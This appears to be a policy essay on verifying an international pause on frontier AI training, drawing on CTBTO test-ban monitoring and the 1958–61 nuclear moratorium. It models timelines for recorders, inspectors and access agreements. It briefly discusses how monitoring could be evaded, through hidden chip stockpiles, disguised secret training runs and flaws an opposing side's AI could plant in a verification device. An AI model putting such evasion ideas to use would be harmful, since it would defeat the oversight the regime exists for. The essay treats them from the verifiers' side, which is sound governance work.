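Negotiating access is the hardest step to predict. Diplomats took from January 1994 to August 1996 to write the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, although an international group of scientists had worked on monitoring methods since 1976. Access can come faster when two governments want it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, and inspectors were visiting bases by July 1988. But the two governments had negotiated that treaty on and off for six years, and the inspectors mainly counted missiles.

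Inspectors also need training. The commission preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) runs a network of monitoring stations, and its *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2001) describes six-month courses for potential analysts. Governments can train a thousand people at once, but each would still need months of training. AI inspectors would also have to practice on equipment that engineers haven't finished yet.

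Both sides then have to trust the devices. Installation can be a small part of the time this all takes, as it was for the network's newest American station, in Antarctica. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that a team prepared for several years and then installed the station in 20 days. The station began sending data in March 2026, and CTBTO certified it on October 5. The preparation was long in large part because the site was hard to reach, and the team had to go by sailboat. A data center is much easier to reach, but rival governments would probably want to watch a recorder operate for at least seven months before relying on it.

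### What AI labor could speed up

AI systems could write the recorders' software, search device designs for flaws and invent new disguises for hidden training. They could also help make companies' training software reproducible. How much time this saves depends on what else is delaying the work.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers need 12 months to finish a recorder and the two governments then spend 9 months attacking it. Meanwhile, diplomats and legislators take 18 months to agree on access, and inspectors then train for another 6. Installation starts when both the recorder and the inspectors are ready and takes 9 months. A trial at busy sites takes 6 more.

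| Change to the plan | Months until the regime is ready |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| AI cuts design to 4 months and installation to 5 | 35 |
| Governments agree on access before the halt | 36 |
| Both | 24 |

AI alone saves only four months, because the finished recorder can't be used until inspectors have access. If governments settle access in advance, the same AI work saves a year.

States might accept an AI-designed device if they could check it without trusting the AI. Each government could build its own copy and have its own engineers and models attack it. This is practical for simple optical parts but much harder for an advanced chip or a large program, where a flaw that one side's model planted might look like an ordinary bug.

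An AI system that judges compliance would need far more trust. Scher and Thiergart describe a mutually trusted AI that evaluates a country's models without revealing their secrets, but they say this would require favorable developments in the technology. They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for then-current systems, but that it might be extremely difficult for later ones. Models have become far more capable since then, so the more optimistic estimate may no longer apply.

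The test-ban network is a modest precedent. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that its member states' technical working group agreed to use NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, to produce the first list of possible explosions and earthquakes. Human analysts then review the list, and states can get the underlying data and reach their own conclusions. Even with these safeguards, acceptance took about twelve years, since researchers published the method in 2013.

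### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They proposed a network of roughly 170 land-based control posts and ten ships. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened negotiations in October and stopped testing within days.

The technical problem then got harder. Citing data from recent underground tests, American officials reported in January 1959 that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had assumed. Later that year the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would produce a much weaker seismic signal. Negotiators had to deal with a way of cheating that nobody had tried. AI inspectors could face the same problem if, two years into a halt, someone invented a new way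 to disguise training.

The two sides also disagreed about access: in 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three. France, which was not part of the talks, tested its first bomb that February. The halt ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The negotiations continued until 1962, when they adjourned indefinitely, according to the chronology in *Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2001). That year the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

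The research continued after the halt failed. Vela Uniform, a program the United States started in 1959 to improve the detection of underground explosions, paid for about 120 standardized seismic stations in some 60 countries during the 1960s. Geologists used the stations' records to help establish the theory of plate tectonics, and governments later relied on the same science to monitor the 150-kiloton limit and to design the CTBT's network. Work done under a halt can therefore be useful even if the halt fails, but this work came too late to help the halt that prompted it.

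### The network behind the later test ban

Most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China have announced no nuclear explosions since 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that year. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

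The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has been building its network for detecting nuclear tests since 1997. The planned network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations detect vibrations in the ground or sound waves in the sea and air, while others collect radioactive particles and gases. CTBTO certifies each station after confirming that it meets the technical requirements.

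| Date | Certified facilities | Share of the planned 337 | Average added per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2001 | 12 | 4% | – |
| End of 2003 | 83 | 25% | 28 |
| March 2007 | 201 | 60% | 36 |
| March 2019 | 297 | 88% | 8 |
| End of 2025 | 307 | 91% | 1.5 |

The start was slow because CTBTO first had to survey sites, buy equipment and get permission from host countries. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003* then reported 36 certifications in a single year. The pace stayed about the same until CTBTO's *Number of certified IMS facilities passes 200 mark* (2007) announced the 201st. CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Global Overview* (2019) lists 25 facilities still at the planning stage, and progress since then has been very slow.

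An unfinished monitoring network can still be useful. The CTBTO's network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, when the CTBTO had certified little more than half of the network's facilities.

Existing equipment sped up the early work considerably. Many of the seismic stations already belonged to earthquake or research programs and only needed upgrades, while most stations of other types had to be built. By mid-2001, 82 of the 170 seismic stations were in place and substantially met the specifications, compared with 21 of the 151 others.

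Getting consent from host countries has taken much longer. After 29 years, 50 of the 89 host states have signed a formal agreement on the facilities in their territory, and 42 of those agreements are in force. The CTBTO worked around this by also accepting interim exchanges of letters. In mid-2001 it had 17 formal agreements, but together with the letters they covered 291 facilities. For example, it certified an Indonesian station at Kappang in 2007, 18 years before its agreement with Indonesia entered into force in 2025.

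Letters do not help where a government is unwilling. Global Issues' *CTBTO's Verification System Thwarts Nuclear Tests* (2016) reported that some states, including Egypt and Iran, had not completed their stations or were not letting them send data. China's stations were also delayed for many years, and CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, chose China for his first official visit in August 2013. Once Beijing was ready, the technical work went quickly, and five Chinese stations were certified within one year (CTBTO 2017).

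Some delays have had other causes. *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities* mentions a French station in Guadeloupe that engineers installed in 2009 and expected to certify only in 2020.

The planners seem to have been roughly right about running costs. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997) estimated that the network needed another $130 million to $140 million of investment and would then cost $80 million to $90 million a year, including staff. American consumer prices have about doubled since then, so that would be $160 million to $180 million a year in today's money. CTBTO's whole budget was $83.5 million in 2001 and, at its fixed exchange rate, $139.3 million in 2025.

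Member states provide most of this money through compulsory dues. They froze the budget for 2026 and 2027. By the end of 2025 they had paid only 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 95 percent a year earlier. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the frozen budget and urged states to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

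Meanwhile, the older stations are wearing out. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate equipment at certified facilities, and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were about to. An AI inspectorate would face this problem sooner, because data centers replace their hardware every few years and inspectors would have to approve the new cabling each time.

On-site inspection, the treaty's strongest tool, is not yet available because states can request it only after the treaty takes effect. Until then, inspectors can only practice. Namibia agreed to host their next full field exercise in 2026, twelve years after the last one.

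### Where the comparison with AI fails

A large underground explosion shakes the ground far beyond the country that sets it off, so stations elsewhere can detect it without that country's permission. If Iran sends no data, its neighbors' stations still make up for much of what is missing. Training an AI model produces no such signal, and a sensor in Japan cannot detect what a data center in Shanghai is computing. Refusing access would therefore do much more damage to an AI regime than it has done to the test ban.

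Other differences make the AI network easier to build. Large data centers already have roads, electricity and fast connections, and most of them are in a few countries. If Washington and Beijing both wanted recorders at 500 sites, installation could go much faster than it did for seismic arrays in Antarctica. They would also have more reason to hurry. The CTBTO's task is to have its network ready when the treaty takes effect, but that date keeps moving back, so there has been no firm deadline for finishing the last stations. Thirty years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a network takes when governments urgently need it.

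The later moratorium has lasted so long partly because the main nuclear powers had less to gain from testing, since they already had working designs and could maintain them with simulations. In 1958 both superpowers still wanted new weapons, which is closer to the position of countries competing in AI. The 1958 moratorium is therefore the better guide to how long a training halt might last, although the later one is the better guide to how building the verification regime might go.

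### The odds of finishing first

A simple model combines the two clocks. Suppose that the hold time and the build time each follow a lognormal distribution, which allows for a few very long delays but no negative times. If H is the median hold time and B the median build time, and both have a spread of 0.5 in their logarithms, the chance that the build finishes first is

P = Φ( ln(H/B) / √(0.5² + 0.5²) ),

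where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A spread of 0.5 means that about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median. With a median build of three years, that is between 1.8 and 4.9 years.

If H is 4 and B is 3, ln(4/3) is 0.288. Dividing by 0.707 gives 0.407, which means the build finishes first about 66 percent of the time. If the median build time rises to five years, that figure falls to about 38 percent.

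| Median build time | Median hold of 2 years | Median hold of 4 years | Median hold of 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 84% | 94% |
| 3 years | 28% | 66% | 84% |
| 5 years | 10% | 38% | 60% |

All the inputs are assumptions, but the earlier examples suggest which column to use. With 10,000 hidden chips, the hold lasted about four years or more only if governments also restricted research on algorithms. Without those restrictions it lasted 1.9 years, which matches the first column, where even a three-year build usually finishes too late. A six-year hold would require inspectors to find most of the hidden chips and political support to last all six years.

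The formula treats the two times as independent, but a quarrel between Washington and Beijing, for example, could both shorten the hold and delay the talks. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of −0.5, the 66 percent would fall only to 63 percent, a much smaller effect than the medians have.

### What happens when the work is late

In the 66 percent case, the build is late about a third of the time, and roughly two fifths of those delays are shorter than a year. Renewing the halt for another year would cover these shorter delays if the halt is ending because an agreement expires or a legislature has lost patience. If hidden chips can already train a dangerous model, renewal would keep the ban legally in force but would not restore its protection.

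Governments could also lower the compute threshold. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, they would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^23 to keep permitted models as weak as before. The lower limit would be fairly easy to enforce at declared sites, although it would make more ordinary research illegal. It would do little against a secret project, because a thousand hidden H100s would cross it in less than ten days and it would not help inspectors find them.

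Partial resumption makes more sense when the unfinished parts of the verification regime, such as secure new chips, are not essential. Opening a few fenced, licensed sites would reduce the pressure from companies and give inspectors experience with real training runs. It would also keep law-abiding developers from falling behind a secret project. But anyone who thinks the next frontier model could be catastrophic would also have reason to fear training runs at the licensed sites.

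If governments can agree on none of these, the halt collapses. The Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests in secret while test-ban talks continued, and about two months after resuming, it set off the most powerful bomb ever exploded. AI companies could move even faster, because chips that had been running models for customers could start training within days, and developers would have years of unused ideas to try. Each country would know that others could do the same, so even a rumor that the halt was about to end might start the race.

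Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what happens if the verification work is late. The agreement might, for example, open a fixed number of fenced sites after three years, if the recorders there had passed their tests, and keep everything else closed for another two. This rule would be vulnerable to the delaying tactics that kept the whaling moratorium in place, but without one, governments would have to improvise while the controls failed.

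### Which preparations save the most time

In the model, completing a year's worth of the build before the halt has the same effect as making the halt last a year longer. It raises the chance of finishing verification in time from 66 to about 80 percent, or from 38 to 51 percent if the median build takes five years. Governments gain this only if they do not postpone the halt to make time for the early work. If the halt ends because algorithms improve, postponing it by a year also shortens it by a year, and the chance returns to 66 percent.

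Access agreements should come first, because money and AI do little to speed them up. Washington and Beijing could follow the CTBTO's example and exchange interim letters that let inspectors into a few commercial data centers while negotiators work on the full treaty. The letters could settle practical matters such as visas, customs clearance for equipment and who may open a recorder. Scher and colleagues argue that measures must be ready for rapid adoption when leaders decide to act, and a tested access agreement would be one of the most useful measures to have ready.

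The two governments could also start examining each other's recorders now. American and Chinese engineers could take apart the same simple device, attack it and agree on what a normal fault looks like. This would not require a halt or reveal any company's models, but it would be slow, especially at first.

Existing equipment can save time too, as the seismic stations did for the CTBTO. Data centers already have power meters, network monitoring and inventories of their chips. If regulators required companies to keep those records in a common format, inspectors would begin with a partly built system. Scher and Thiergart also list chip tracking and protecting finished models against theft among the work that must start early. Governments have reason to want both even if no halt ever comes.

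Training a first group of inspectors would cost little by comparison. A few hundred people who had spent six months in working data centers could begin inspecting on the first day of a halt and train the next group on the job. If governments have only a year or two to prepare, they would gain more from access letters, joint tests of simple recorders and trained inspectors than from an early start on secure new chips.
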